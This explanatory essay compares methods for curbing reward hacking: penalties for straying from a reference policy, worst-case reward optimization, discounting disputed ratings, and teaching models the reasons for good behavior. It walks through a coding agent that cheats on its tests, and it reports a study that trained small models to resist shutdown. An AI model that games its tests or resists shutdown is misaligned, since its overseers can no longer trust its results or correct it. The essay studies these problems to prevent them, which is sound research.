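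TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025) rightly calls for a plan to check that audit-selection models bring the expected benefits and to correct them when they drift. But TIGTA also wants the IRS to use audit results to refine the models continuously. This would bring back the problem of selective labels if the IRS retrained only on returns that the models selected, so it would need to include random audits.

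### Penalties for straying from a trusted policy

Developers can build a constraint into an agent's training by subtracting a penalty from the reward as the agent moves away from a reference policy whose behavior they already consider acceptable.

*Correlated Proxies* proposed a version of this in which the agent maximizes

*J(π, proxy) − λ·√χ²*

Here *J(π, proxy)* is the proxy return of the new policy *π*, and *χ²* measures how far the new policy's behavior has moved from the reference policy's. *χ²* is calculated by squaring each situation-action pair's share of the new policy's behavior, dividing by the pair's share of the reference policy's behavior, adding up the results and subtracting 1. An action that the reference policy rarely takes therefore adds a lot to *χ²* if the new policy takes it often. The weight *λ* equals *σ·√(1 − r²)*, where *σ* is the standard deviation of the proxy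 reward under the reference policy and *r* is its correlation with the true reward there, so a weaker correlation makes the penalty larger.

Suppose a coding agent writes failing code 50 percent of the time, passes its tests honestly 49 percent of the time, and cheats 1 percent of the time. The tests reward honest passes and cheating equally. If the agent switches to passing honestly every time, *χ²* is about 1. If it switches to cheating every time, *χ²* is 99. The penalty therefore separates two policies that earn the same reward, without anyone having to identify the cheating.

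### Planning for the worst plausible reward

Liu and colleagues, in their April 2026 paper, replace the single proxy with every reward that correlates with it to degree *r* under the reference policy. The agent chooses the policy whose result is best when the true reward is the least favorable one in that set:

*max over π of [ min over R of J(π, R) ]*

Each *R* in the set also has the same mean and standard deviation under the reference policy. The researchers solve the inner problem exactly. If the proxy is rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, and *P* is its average under the new policy, the agent maximizes

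*r·P − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − P²)*

The agent's true reward provably exceeds the reference policy's by at least this amount, measured in standard deviations of the true reward. The guarantee holds only if the true reward belongs to the set and the agent avoids actions that the reference policy never takes. The correlation provides no information about those actions, so the worst case can be arbitrarily bad.

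The table applies both formulas to the coding agent, with a correlation of 0.9. The reference policy scores 0 on each.

| New behavior | Proxy reward | Score with penalty for straying | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always passes honestly | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Always cheats | 1 | −3.3 | −3.4 |

Both methods rank the honest policy higher. The worst-case method penalizes that policy less because it doesn't count movement that the proxy accounts for (the *P²* in the formula).

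If the rare 1 percent were a brilliant new technique instead of cheating, the numbers would be the same, and both methods would steer the agent away from it. This is the main drawback of staying close to a reference policy. A strong penalty might have prevented discoveries like AlphaGo Zero's new corner patterns.

Liu and colleagues tested their method on a language model and in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy, glucose treatment and tomato watering. In the pandemic simulation, for example, the proxy left out the political cost of restrictions. For the language model, the proxy was a small reward model, and a reward model more than a hundred times as large provided the true reward. In the main comparisons, the new method had the best worst-case results and a true reward competitive with that of the older penalty.

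The new method optimizes worst-case reward, so it should win on that measure. True reward is the fairer test, and there the new method is only competitive. This suggests that the extra protection does little harm to ordinary performance in these settings but doesn't clearly improve it. The researchers also drew 1,000 possible true rewards at each of several correlations for the traffic and pandemic settings. The new method generally had a higher average and less variation than the older one, though the draws came from the same kind of set that the new method's theory assumes.

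A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and the distance between cars. This makes the worst case more realistic, and the weights show designers which features an agent could exploit. But this version did worse when the true reward depended on features missing from its list.

In practice, the hardest part is choosing *r*, because nobody can calculate a correlation with a reward they can't observe. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The values they chose ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose, and they acknowledge that no principled method exists for choosing them. A developer who wants faster progress can assume a high correlation, much as an agency can pick a convenient baseline year for a cap.

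### Discounting doubtful rewards

A third approach is to give a reward less weight when there are signs that it may be wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reduces the weight as disagreement grows, both among several copies of the agent's estimate of how good an action is and among the people who rate the action.

For example, suppose the discount is the standard deviation of the ratings. Three reviewers give one solution 10, 10 and 1, and another solution 5, 5 and 5. The first has the higher average, 7 against 5, but after the discount it scores about 1.8 and the second still scores 5. If the low rating came from the one reviewer who noticed a trick, the discount has prevented an exploit.

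Singha reports up to 93.6 percent fewer reward-hacking incidents than with other methods, and almost no safety violations with 10 to 30 percent random noise in the ratings. The largest reduction came in small grid worlds, where an agent moves between squares. The three annotators were simulated, and their random errors may make them disagree in a way that suits the method better than real people's disagreements would.

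Discounting a reward when reviewers disagree assumes that the reward's errors grow with disagreement. If three reviewers all fall for the same exploit and give it a 9, no discount applies. Training this way therefore rewards exploits that fool every reviewer, which are the worst kind. The discount also penalizes original work on which experts honestly differ.

In the tax simulations by Henderson and colleagues, the optimistic method instead added a bonus where predictions disagreed. Each choice makes sense in its setting. An audit reveals something close to the true outcome, so an uncertain return is worth examining for the information. An agent that tries an uncertain action gets only another reading of the same imperfect reward, which can make it more confident even if it is no more accurate.

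### Teaching the reason for a behavior

These methods leave the flawed reward in place and make it harder to exploit. Developers can also try to change what the agent is disposed to do. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026) compared ways of doing this on older versions of Anthropic's Claude. One way was to train a model directly on cases like those in a test of misbehavior. This improved its score on the test, which had become a proxy for good behavior, but did not improve its behavior in separate audits that checked other situations.

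Teaching a model the reasons for good behavior improved its conduct in situations further from its training. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and its own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma. Training on documents that explain how Claude should act and why also helped, as did training on stories of AI systems behaving well.

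*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) tried a small version of this with models of about 4 billion parameters. The researchers taught models to put the final answer to a math problem in a box, to show concern for animal welfare, and to resist being shut down. They then checked whether each behavior appeared in other situations, such as boxed answers to non-math questions. They conclude that training on the reason for a behavior transfers better than training on examples alone.

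Developers would want to prevent resistance to shutdown, so the technique may cause bad lessons to generalize as readily as good ones. It also provides no guarantee like the one for worst-case rewards. Developers have to check the result with tests that differ from the training material, and those tests stop being independent checks if developers train on them.

### Whether to constrain the optimizer or replace its target

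People who want to replace the target argue that a system with a constraint still optimizes for the wrong thing. The IRS halved its EITC audits without settling on a new target, and halving alone would leave the ratio between Black and other claimants' audit rates unchanged. In the health care study by Obermeyer and colleagues, a new target nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group without a cap. A constraint also has a cost every year, while a better target may have none once it is in place.

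Supporters of constraints reply that the next target will be flawed too, as the theorem by Skalse and colleagues implies for nearly any proxy. When Beigi and colleagues closed two of the three holes in their coding tests, exploitation moved to the third. A limit on behavior can work against flaws nobody has found yet. It also delays exploitation, which matters most with an agent that learns exploits quickly.

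The disagreement is partly about how well designers can measure what they want. For unpaid tax, the IRS can use random audits to compare targets before adopting one, and its model can only rank returns, so replacing the target is the better first step. It should be combined with a floor for the kinds of evasion that random audits miss. A capable coding agent may be able to tamper with its tests, which may also have holes that no one knows about, so relying on a better target alone is risky.

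In the worst-case formula, the weight on the penalty relative to the weight on the proxy is *√(1 − r²)/r*, where *r* is the correlation. This ratio is about 2.3 when the correlation is 0.4, the value Liu and colleagues chose for the language model, and about 0.5 when the correlation is 0.9. A designer who improves the target can therefore loosen the constraint and recover some of the discoveries it was blocking. But a higher score on the new target isn't evidence that the correlation has improved, so the designer needs to find that evidence elsewhere.
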